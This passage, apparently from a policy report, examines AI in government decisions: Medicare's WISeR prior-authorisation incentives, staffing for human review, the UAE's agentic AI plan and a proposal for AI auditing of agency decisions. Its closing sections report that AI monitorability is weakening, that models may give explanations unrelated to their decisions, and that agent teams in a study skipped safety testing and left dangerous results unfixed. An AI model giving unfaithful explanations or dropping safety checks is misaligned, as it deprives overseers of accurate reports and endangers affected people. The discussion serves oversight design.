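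By June 2025 the VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them on the tool's list of 2,000. One covered maintenance of a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. We can't tell from these figures how many errors the reviewers caught. They may have rejected nearly all the bad suggestions, but it's also possible that the VA had not finished cancelling contracts or had not disclosed most of the ones it cancelled.

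The savings are uncertain too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) that some of the savings DOGE claimed across all agencies were incorrect or lacked evidence.

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." A rough tool could still have been useful for deciding what to read first. Spending half an hour on each of 76,000 contracts would take 38,000 hours, or about 285 people working for a month. Spending two hours on each of 2,000 flagged contracts would take about 30 people the same time. This would work only if those 30 people could read the whole contract, ask the hospital what it was for and overrule the tool.

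### Contractors who earn money from refusals

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or over or have a disability, traditionally paid for most procedures without asking doctors to seek permission first. Under its WISeR model, which began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031, six private companies use AI to review 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or waste. These companies, which employ the reviewers, have a direct financial interest in the outcome.

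For years, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later to get the injection (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

A doctor in Curry's state can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*, so two similar patients in different states could get different decisions. The AI can support an approval or a refusal, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit as often as she likes and ask to discuss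 the case with another clinician. Once Medicare denies a claim, the patient can appeal.

On paper, this resembles Canada's visa system, in which only an officer can refuse, except that Canada pays no one per refusal. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that a company earns a share of what Medicare would have spent on each service the company refuses. GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) notes that Medicare instead reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of doing the review.

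Suppose Medicare would have paid $2,000 for a procedure and the company's share is 15%. (The American Hospital Association put the range at 10% to 20%, according to HFMA, an association for health finance managers.) Ignoring a discount that CMS also applies, the company earns $300 if its refusal stands and nothing if it approves. If each refusal costs the company an extra $100, because a clinician must read the file and the doctor may resubmit, refusing is profitable as long as doctors and patients overturn fewer than two-thirds of its refusals.

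CMS pays companies less if their decisions are slow or inaccurate, but the reduction is only 5% to 10%, according to a CMS reporting guide that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. In the example, a 10% cut would lower the break-even overturn rate from 67% to 63%.

Other safeguards are stronger. A company earns nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, can be paid only once per patient for each service, and must bear the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end the contract. But a wrongful refusal costs the company nothing unless someone challenges it or an audit finds it, and patients in pain may give up. CMS's published method sets out what the companies earn but doesn't cover how they pay their clinicians. Clinicians might feel much more pressure to refuse if they have a target than if they earn a flat salary.

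### What went wrong in the first months

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises about 1,000 pages of the records that EFF obtained. Companies were supposed to respond within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

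CMS noticed the problems and, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care*, wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and told Zyter, in Arizona, that the company had sent no decision letters. It questioned Virtix about its pattern of refusals and its blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon accepted full responsibility. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

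Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept to the date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. This would be much better for patients than Robodebt's default, which was to raise a debt against people who did not reply, but doctors would still have to send in requests that nobody checked. Under M-25-21, AI that allocates care in public insurance is presumed to be high-impact, and so must be tested before launch. A pilot can be exempt if it is of "limited scale and duration", but a six-year programme in six states would be hard to fit within that condition.

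The refusal figures are harder to interpret. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) cites early data showing that the company in Texas initially approved 62% of requests. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers in three other markets refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025. WISeR covers services chosen because CMS suspected waste, so a higher refusal rate might be justified. Doctors new to the process may also have left out paperwork. Complaints from clinics are evidence of delay, but clinics also lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure.

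The best evidence of delay comes from a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. As Hanson notes, CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. To find out, CMS could have doctors with no stake in the result re-examine a random sample of refusals and approvals. It could then publish how often the doctors disagreed with the original decisions.

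CMS has started to exempt doctors with good records, beginning with Washington state in July. A doctor qualifies if the company approves at least 90% of her requests, with a minimum of ten. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but the company decides whether she reaches 90%, and if she does, it can no longer earn money from her patients.

Congress may settle the matter first. In May GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has approved language that would cut off the programme's funding.

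### "Untenable"

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don’t have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back. He proposed giving them as few privileges and as small a role as possible, instead of requiring a person's approval. They would run alone only where the department had a strong framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. Staff would then monitor the networks and tools continuously. He also called for regulation of AI companies.

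Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He favours keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who gives the child the gun is responsible for what happens.

Rojas works in security, where his substitutes make sense because an agent that can't reach the payroll system can't damage it. The substitutes do much less for administrative decisions. An agent permitted only to approve or refuse farm loans could refuse the wrong farmers all year without exceeding its privileges, and a network monitor would detect nothing unusual. Phogat is right that the agency remains responsible, but it still needs staff to check the agent's decisions.

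### What five people can do

Whether an agency can afford human checking depends on how much checking it wants. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, an official needs ten minutes to check one, and a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year. Suppose also that the AI gets 2% of decisions wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they check.

| | Check every decision | Check a random 5% |
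|---|---|---|
| Hours a year | 167,000 | 8,300 |
| Full-time staff | 104 | 5 |
| Errors corrected, out of 20,000 | 12,000 | 600 |
| Errors left | 8,000 | 19,400 |

If an employee costs $150,000 a year with overheads, checking every decision costs about $16 per decision. That is expensive for a change of address but not for a spinal operation, so full checking can't be "untenable" for every kind of decision unless the agency isn't allowed to hire. The table also overstates how well full checking works, because it assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. If they did so for 1% of correct decisions, there would still be 17,800 errors.

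The 5% sample would correct very few individual mistakes, but it is useful for supervising the system. Reviewers would find errors in 1.2% of the files they checked. If the agency knew from planted errors that reviewers catch 60% of errors, it could divide 1.2% by 0.6 to recover the true rate of 2%. With 50,000 files, chance would put this estimate off by less than 0.2 percentage points in most years. Uncertainty about the reviewers' catch rate matters more. If that rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the true error rate could be from 1.7% to 2.4%.

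Checking a sample can also lead an agency to correct far more errors than the sample contains. If half of the 20,000 errors had one cause, such as the AI misreading payslips from employers who pay weekly, the sample would contain about 500 of them, and reviewers would notice about 300. If someone saw the pattern, the agency could fix the fault and rerun every affected file, which would correct all 10,000. Five people would then have corrected nearly as many errors as the 104. But the agency has to be willing to apply the correction to everyone affected, and the department behind Robodebt was not.

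The sample would also quickly show if the system got worse. Reviewers would normally find 11 or 12 errors a week, but about 35 if a faulty update tripled the error rate.

The agency should sample small groups, and refusals, more heavily. If 400 of the million applicants are foster carers, a 5% sample would include about 20 of them, and the AI could be wrong about one in ten foster carers without the reviewers noticing a problem. Everyone outside the sample still needs a way to reach a person.

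### When experienced staff leave

The 60% depends on who the five employees are, although the arithmetic treats any five as equal. A nurse or an experienced contracting officer would know what a ceiling lift is for, but someone hired to work through the list might accept the model's explanation that the contract was for support services because it sounds reasonable.

The VA may be short of people who can check its AI. U.S. Medicine reports that the department is reorganising its contracting offices but, as of February 2026, had no plan that covered every part of the change. Brookings found that outside companies had helped to develop 72% of the AI uses in operation for which agencies gave details. If the officials who know the work have left, the company that built a system may be the only one able to tell whether it is working.

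Training suffers more slowly. The VA receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one in early 2025. That March, a senior official wrote to DOGE that, with AI and other changes, only the most complex claims should eventually take more than a few days. Veterans would welcome faster decisions, but new examiners have usually learned on simple claims, and under this plan they would see mainly the hard ones. In ten years, the VA might have few people with enough experience of ordinary claims to notice when the AI got one wrong.

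The ability to take work back from AI is the hardest thing for an agency to recover. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, but doesn't specify who should do the work afterwards. If WISeR stopped, Medicare's ordinary contractors, which still process the claims, could go back to paying most of them without prior approval, though Medicare would then pay for some wasteful treatment. But a benefits agency can't approve everyone, and its claimants can't wait while it recruits staff to decide their cases.

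In the example, deciding a case from scratch might take half an hour rather than ten minutes, so a million cases would need about 310 staff. The five reviewers could decide 16,000 a year, while more than 80,000 new cases arrived every month. Managers would therefore be under great pressure to keep a system running even after finding a serious fault in it.

An agency could keep some of this skill by having officials decide a random 1% of ordinary cases without seeing the AI's answer. That would take about three full-time staff. New employees would learn on real cases, and the agency could compare staff decisions with the AI's. Three people couldn't replace the AI on a million cases, so the agency would also need to know which former staff or neighbouring agencies it could call on, and which payments it would continue automatically until help arrived.

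## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of government with AI agents

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that 50% of federal sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The UAE has promised to train all 80,000 of its federal employees to work with AI, whereas US agencies have been losing staff as they adopt it.

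The deadline is a little vague and could fall in April 2028 or several months later. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) quotes a promise made in June to finish "within the next two years". Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026) reports that in late November officials were still promising to finish within two years.

### Ministers with a target to meet

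The president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, ordered the programme. Vice President Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed oversees it, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers, directors general and their organisations on their ability to adopt the change, speed in implementing it and mastery of AI tools. The published criteria don't include whether decisions are correct.

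In May the Cabinet put each minister or agency head in charge of a team that must convert at least half of the organisation's services and operations to AI agents. These teams also set targets and choose the indicators that measure progress, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Ministers whose assessments depend on fast adoption therefore help decide how to measure it, much as Canadian departments score their own systems. A self-assessment will also help determine whether a system counts as agentic, according to Al Hammadi in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*.

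"50%" could mean half of services or half of transactions. Suppose an agency runs ten services, and permit renewals account for 90% of its transactions. If AI agents take over the five smallest services, they run half of the services but handle less than 6% of the transactions. They would handle 90% of the transactions if they took over only renewals, which is one service in ten.

The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November also aims to halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90% (Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026)). An agency that already gets 95% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate. The target makes sense if it means removing 90% of errors, which would cut that agency's error rate from 5% to 0.5%. Someone would first have to measure how often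 officials are wrong now, and the Cabinet's announcement gives no starting figure.

The training covers everyone from ministers to new recruits. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the government will link the training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews, and wants the 80,000 employees to have the productive capacity of 800,000. If an official who used to decide ten cases a day became responsible for a hundred, she would have less than five minutes for each. That could work only if she examined a few closely instead of checking them all.

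Universities and technology companies are helping with the courses, and nine companies joined in November, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). Officials describe the programme mainly as training in AI tools. Employees will also need to learn to recognise when an agent is wrong, but the public descriptions don't show how much time the courses spend on that.

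### What already runs

Most of the plan had yet to be carried out in early December 2026. The government launched its first four agents on 20 May, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as helping staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for employees answering enquiries. Al Gergawi's own ministry had about 140 AI assistants in use by then.

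Some services report good results. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026) gives an average waiting time of eight seconds in the first half of the year, with 97% of enquiries resolved at first contact. According to Al Jundi's *World Economic Forum Highlights UAE Model for Agentic AI in Government Transformation*, an assistant for government employees automatically resolved more than 80% of questions about employment rules. Neither resolution rate shows how many answers were right. Explaining annual leave rules is also much less risky than deciding whether someone may stay in the country.

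Zawya reported that the government told federal organisations in June to choose one service or operation each and launch it with agentic AI within 90 days, a period that ended around 8 September. A day later, Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) described the first phase as building skills, surveying services and setting priorities, and reported that the organisations' projects would start in the coming phase. Either some launches were late or "launch" meant something less than a working service. The last of the June plan's three stages covered only requirements and initial plans.

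On 9 August, more than 100 officials met to start the programme's strategic part, which extends beyond public services to areas including policymaking, forecasting, government structures and performance (Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*). Another August workshop introduced FedAI, a shared platform through which agencies will use commercial and open-source models. In September the government launched an AI adviser for the Cabinet (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). AI could therefore contribute to setting rules, the first of the eight functions, as well as to individual cases.

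### Who leads and who decides

The government says that AI will act independently and that humans will lead, two claims that are hard to reconcile. In April the prime minister praised models that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". In May, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* described the planned models as capable of "making decisions independently". But the prime minister also promised in April that "People come first", and the main principle at the August workshop was that "humans lead and Agentic AI enables".

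These statements are compatible if leading means setting goals. *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), a statement by an OECD working group of officials from several governments, describes agentic AI as a system that plans the steps after a person sets the goal and the boundaries. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the statement gives only its authors' views.) A minister could then lead by setting the criteria for residency, while an agent refuses a particular applicant. Most people who hear that humans lead would probably expect a person to make that refusal.

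Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026) reports that officials at the August workshop discussed frameworks for classifying strategic tasks. It doesn't give the categories, so we can't tell which tasks, if any, only a person may do.

The prime minister also expects AI to evaluate results and make improvements in real time. AI would then help supervise the whole system, which is the seventh function, and a procedure might change between one applicant and the next. Finland requires agencies to retest an automated procedure whenever they change it.

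### Renewing a nurse's residency

Mira, an AI assistant that will handle government services on people's behalf, is the clearest example of the UAE's plan. It is due to start in March 2027 with a first group of services, including residency, and to cover all government services by the end of that year. Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, reports that it will draw on information held by different government bodies, process requirements and prepare documents. The launch announcement leaves open who will make the final decision.

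Suppose a nurse in Sharjah needs to renew her residency. Her hospital changed its registered name last year, so one database shows that her employer no longer exists. The table shows one way her case could proceed. The human checks in it are suggestions, and the government has not announced them.

| Stage | What an agent could do alone | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Notice that her permit is about to expire and offer to renew it | She declines or asks for a member of staff |
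| Facts | Collect her identity, job and insurance records | She corrects a record before the agent relies on it |
| Conflict | Try to match the hospital's old and new names | An official telephones the hospital |
| Decision | Approve the renewal if she meets every fixed condition | An official decides any case the agent would refuse |
| Records | Update her permit and linked records | An official pauses the updates or reverses them together |
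| Afterwards | Send her the decision and the reasons | A reviewer decides afresh, and a named manager answers for errors |

Without those checks, the agent might record her as unemployed and refuse the renewal. Another agency's agent could then use that official record with no sign that it was wrong. The Cabinet has approved policies that make digital records the official source of core data and let agencies share the data they collect. Sharing saves people from giving the same details many times, but one wrong entry can affect every service that uses the record.

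### Why agents are harder to oversee than a score

Allegheny County's screening tool produces one score at one point in a case, and when some scores were wrong, staff could still read the correct records. An agent that edits records can destroy the evidence a person would need to catch its mistake, so the agency has to keep the earlier version and a log of every change. Old software may make this difficult, as Dutch officials found when they couldn't delete a wrong code from their benefit and tax systems.

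Small errors also add up over many steps. If the nurse's renewal takes 12 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, about 11% of renewals will contain at least one error. The share of wrong decisions should be lower, because an agent may correct some of its mistakes and others won't affect the outcome. But an agency that tested only the individual steps would still greatly underestimate how often whole renewals go wrong.

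Having a person approve every step is a poor solution. At a minute per step, 100,000 renewals would take 20,000 hours, the work of 12 or 13 full-time staff, and an official would have little chance to see how the steps fit together. The agency could instead have an official spend half an hour on each renewal that the agent proposed to refuse or for which it found conflicting records. If 5% of renewals needed this review, it would take 2,500 hours, less than two full-time jobs. The agency would still need to check a sample of the approvals, because the agent can miss a conflict.

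Agents also follow processes that run through several ministries, whereas responsibility in Weber's model follows the organisation chart (World Economic Forum, 2026). In the nurse's case, one ministry might keep the job record, another authority might issue the permit and a company might supply the model. Each could show that its own part had worked as designed.

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) examined how well existing offices could cope with this by interviewing six German officials from six agencies. Separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity could veto a project, but they mostly became involved at particular moments, such as when it began or started to use new data. Oversight largely stopped after approval. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to these units,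 to avoid conflict.

That arrangement suits software that changes little after approval. An agent can create new situations every day, too many for a separate unit to discuss with the project team one by one. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents must do much of the daily oversight themselves, with some central coordination. They also found that staff outside digital units often had few technical skills and saw oversight as an extra burden. Six people, all recruited through a course that Schmitz coordinated, can't represent the German civil service, let alone the UAE's. But their account of one-off approvals fits the Finnish and Canadian rules, which rely heavily on documents that agencies complete before launch.

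### Which safeguards are public

The UAE's published safeguards mostly concern security and delivery. The government has promised to introduce agents in phases, assess their performance, and run at least 90% of the systems on secure government infrastructure. The Cabinet has also approved a section on AI in its procurement rules and ordered a draft law on AI in health care that will cover legal liability and patients' rights.

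The announcements don't offer the nurse anything similar. They include no general right to reach a person or have an official decide her case from scratch, and no rule on who is responsible for an error that passes through several agencies. They also don't include error rates for the agents already in use. Internal rules or existing UAE law may cover some of this, but the nurse would have to know about them to use them.

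Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has at least published guidance for agencies that build or use agents, though it covers only best practice, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. The UAE isn't the only government whose plans for AI are ahead of its rules. Members of the OECD working group agreed that AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe and trustworthy.

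### What a deadline does to caution

There is a good case for a deadline. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of 36 member governments use AI, but that many pilots have little potential to grow, partly because agencies struggle to measure results. A minister who must convert half of an organisation by a set date has a strong reason to finish projects and replace the old databases that delay them. The Dutch student grants office, which had no such deadline, took decades to automate.

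The deadline also affects which services agencies choose. At the June workshop, officials discussed choosing operations by the number of transactions and users, the clarity of the procedure, the quality of the data and the likely effect on cost and satisfaction. These are sensible criteria, and a common, well-documented service is easier to test. But the reported list doesn't include how much harm a wrong decision would do or whether the agency could reverse it. Both are central to Canada's impact levels. Residency renewals would probably score well on the UAE's criteria despite the harm a wrong refusal could do.

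Pressure can also stop bad news from reaching senior leaders. In the UAE, an official who finds a serious fault a week before launch must report it to a minister whose own assessment depends on speed, which gives the official a reason to stay quiet. Robodebt's managers left staff warnings out of their reports, and Medicare launched its AI reviews despite a contractor's warning. Nobody has reported a similar failure in the UAE's programme.

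The government could change that incentive while keeping the deadline. It could count a service towards the 50% only after people outside the agency had checked a random sample of its decisions. It could also let a minister postpone a launch without penalty if the agency published the fault it had found. Otherwise, agencies may find it easiest to reach 50% by calling ordinary assistants "agents". Relabelling them would make the figure less meaningful but do less harm than letting untested agents decide people's cases.

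### What other countries can learn from it

The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies. Its Federal National Council is mainly advisory, and the rulers appoint half of its members. In July, ministers discussed some of the council's requests and recommendations at the same meeting where they reviewed the AI programme and proposed changes to the residency system (Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026)). A small group of leaders can therefore change the law, the data and the procedures together, and order every ministry to connect to one platform. The German officials had no comparable way to settle disputes between departments.

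Other governments could learn a lot from the plan's technical results, such as whether agents can pass cases reliably between ministries, how much time this saves and which old systems cause trouble. They will learn less about whether the public accepts decisions by agents, because voters can't remove the people in charge. Most residents are foreign nationals, and those who depend on the government for their right to stay may be reluctant to complain about it. A lack of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that people accept the agents' decisions.

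Robodebt ran for four years in a democracy, so elections don't guarantee better results. But Australians eventually learned what had gone wrong because journalists, charities, courts and a royal commission could investigate the government and publish what they found. When Mira starts handling residency, the UAE could provide some of that evidence itself by publishing how many renewals the AI agents recommended refusing, how often officials approved them anyway, and how long it took to correct a wrong record in every agency that had used it.

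## A proposal to have AI systems audit agency decisions

Nobody outside an agency reads most of its decisions. Courts see the few that people appeal, and legislators hear mainly about the ones that cause a scandal. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, suggests that AI could read every decision, compare similar cases and pick out the ones that people should examine. His proposal is for American law and has not been tested.

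### The three earlier settlements

Agencies employ experts because some problems are too complicated for judges and legislators, but the same complexity makes the experts' decisions hard for judges and legislators to check. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". He describes three *settlements* in the history of American law, each of which let the government use new technology and expertise while keeping some control over them.

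Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, largely because courts and state legislatures couldn't work out what a fair railway freight rate was. Over the next few decades, the Supreme Court mostly stopped asking whether the commission's rates were wise and asked instead whether it had followed a fair procedure and had enough evidence on its record.

The Depression then led to agencies that dealt with millions of people at once. The Social Security Administration registered 26 million workers in four months using punch cards. Congress responded in 1946 with the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets procedures for making rules and deciding cases and lets courts check that agencies followed them.

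The third settlement came with environmental and safety laws that relied on computer models. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. While the court was considering the case, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

Each time, courts checked procedure because they couldn't check substance. A judge can tell whether an agency answered an objection, but not whether its model of air pollution is right. The procedures also accumulate. A recent rule changed only one number, the US limit on fine particles in the air, yet it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. By contrast, a standard letter refusing someone benefits can satisfy the law without telling them what went wrong.

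The Supreme Court has since dismantled much of this. It overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and in June 2026 it ended a 90-year-old rule that let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks the court is sacrificing expertise to try to make government simple enough to understand. Party politics may explain some of these rulings just as well, which he partly accepts. His proposal would keep complex agencies and make them easier to check, so it doesn't depend on the court's motives.

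### What would change for agencies, courts and citizens

Under Caputo's plan, an agency would have to keep a *Model and System Dossier* on each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover what the system decides, where its data came from, how accurate it is for different groups, how it performed when testers tried to make it fail, and which officials are responsible. It would also show whether human reviewers ever use their discretion. Finland and the US budget office already require some of this. The dossier would become part of the official record of a decision, so a claimant could go to court over a gap in it.

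The agency would also have to give notice when a model update materially changed the results. Suppose the old version relied mostly on a claimant's work history and the new one relies on medical evidence. Claimants need to know about the change even if both versions refuse the same share of claims, because they now have to send different documents.

Courts would practise what Caputo calls "deference to audit". If an agency had tested and monitored its system, and independent auditors had confirmed this, judges would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed. If the court found such a flaw, it would often order the agency to repair the system but leave past decisions in place, because cancelling them all could cut off people whose claims were sound.

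Citizens would get a letter explaining the actual reason for a refusal and what evidence might change the decision, along with help with deadlines and forms. They could also gain from other people's appeals, because a correction to a shared model applies to every case the model handles, while a ruling against one biased official may not improve even that official's later decisions.

Caputo believes agencies could build this much with current technology. He treats the next step, in which an AI system reads every decision another system makes, as more speculative. This review would work best for claims with fairly definite criteria. He wants people to make the choices that depend on values, and warns that an agency could otherwise present a political choice as a technical one.

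### One office refuses twice as often

Suppose officials in a benefits agency's 20 offices decide 40,000 disability claims a year, 2,000 per office, and refuse 10,000 of them. An auditing system that compares the refusals also needs the approvals, because nobody can calculate an office's refusal rate from its refusals alone. For each refused claimant, the system looks for approved claimants with similar medical evidence, age and work history.

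In 19 of the offices, officials refuse about 24% of claims. At the Harbour Street office they refuse about 48%, though the facts of the claims look much the same. Harbour Street refuses about 950 claims in total, and would refuse about 475 at the other offices' rate.

Chance can't explain a gap that large, but it could explain a similar gap for one official. If 1,000 officials decided 40 claims each, and each claim had the same 24% chance of refusal, about one official would refuse 19 or more by chance, roughly twice the average. A system that compares all officials with one another will nearly always find someone whose record looks odd.

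The system pairs each of 60 Harbour Street refusals with a similar claim that another office approved, and sends all 120 files to a panel of three people. At half an hour a file, each member spends 60 hours reading them. Reading all 40,000 files would take one person 20,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

The panel soon finds a likely cause. The law supports people who are "unable to work regularly". Officials at Harbour Street treat someone who can manage three mornings a week as able to work, but officials elsewhere don't.

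The panel must now decide which reading is right. The difference the audit found isn't necessarily an error, and Harbour Street could be the only office applying the law correctly. A current AI model could write a good legal opinion for either side. But the choice determines what thousands of people will receive, so it should be made by people who have the legal authority to make it and must defend it in court.

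The panel must also judge whether the paired cases are really alike. Perhaps officials at Harbour Street interview claimants in person and learn things they never write down. If so, the files would look the same even though the claimants were different.

The audit system then has to recommend a remedy. If Harbour Street was too strict, the agency could reopen all 950 refusals, although about half would probably stand. If the other offices were too generous, someone has to decide whether to stop payments to people who have done nothing wrong and now depend on the money. The system can count how many people each option would affect, but it has no authority to choose an option.

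The panel would do better to read the files without knowing which office handled them or what it decided. People who know that a system has flagged an office for harshness will expect to find harsh decisions.

This method finds inconsistency, so it would miss a wrong rule that every office applied the same way, like Robodebt's averaging. To catch such a fault, an auditor would have to check the rule against the statute or compare decisions with evidence the agency had ignored, such as payslips.

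The comparison also gets weaker if the agency replaces the officials in all 20 offices with one AI model, because no office will then stand out. The auditor could still run the same test files through the old and new versions of the model to see whether its decisions have drifted. The auditor could also change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name, and see whether the result changes.

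### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

An agency might well use the same model, or a closely related one, both to decide claims and to audit them. Suppose the deciding model gets 2,000 of the 40,000 claims wrong, and the auditor caught 80% of the errors that staff planted to test it. But half of the real errors come from a mistake that both models make, such as treating a gap in someone's medical records as a sign of recovery.

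| | Auditor shares none of the errors | Auditor shares half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors the auditor catches | 1,600 | 800 |
| Errors left | 400 | 1,200 |
| Errors the agency believes are left | 400 | 200 |

When the auditor shares half of the errors, it reports 800. The agency divides 800 by 80% and concludes that there were 1,000 errors. It therefore believes that 200 remain, when the true figure is 1,200.

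Auditing with another company's model should help, though perhaps less than hoped. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, points out that AI systems in government often share tools, training data and evaluation methods. A trick that defeats one model sometimes works on another developer's model too. Officials who decide a random sample of claims without seeing either model's answer would provide a more independent check.

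The deciding model's own explanations are also an unreliable check. Caputo accepts that a model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that one AI agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The institute's tests indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

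This is a problem for Caputo's most ambitious idea, the hope that researchers will eventually be able to inspect how a model reached a decision, so that courts could go back to checking substance. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of being open to scrutiny, but so far that seems to be happening. For now, an auditor that works out each claim afresh from the evidence is safer than one that judges whether the first model's reasons sound right.

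### Leaving the check to another agent

A large audit would probably use a team of AI agents, with one reading medical evidence, another comparing offices and a third writing the summary. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether teams behave as safely as a single agent. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

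Sometimes one agent did the whole job, while in the basic team version a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An agency therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or predict how a team will behave by testing one agent.

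The transcripts suggest that no agent in a team took responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to give every agent a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this raised teams' performance to that of single agents.

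All five models came from Anthropic, and writing software is different from auditing benefit claims, but an audit could fail in the same way. The agent reading medical evidence might notice that Harbour Street ignores part-time work, but do nothing because its instructions cover only medical evidence. The agency should therefore give one agent responsibility for the whole audit, and put a named official in charge of that agent. It should also test the complete team on files with a known fault, since each agent could pass its own test while the team missed the fault.

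### Who controls the auditor

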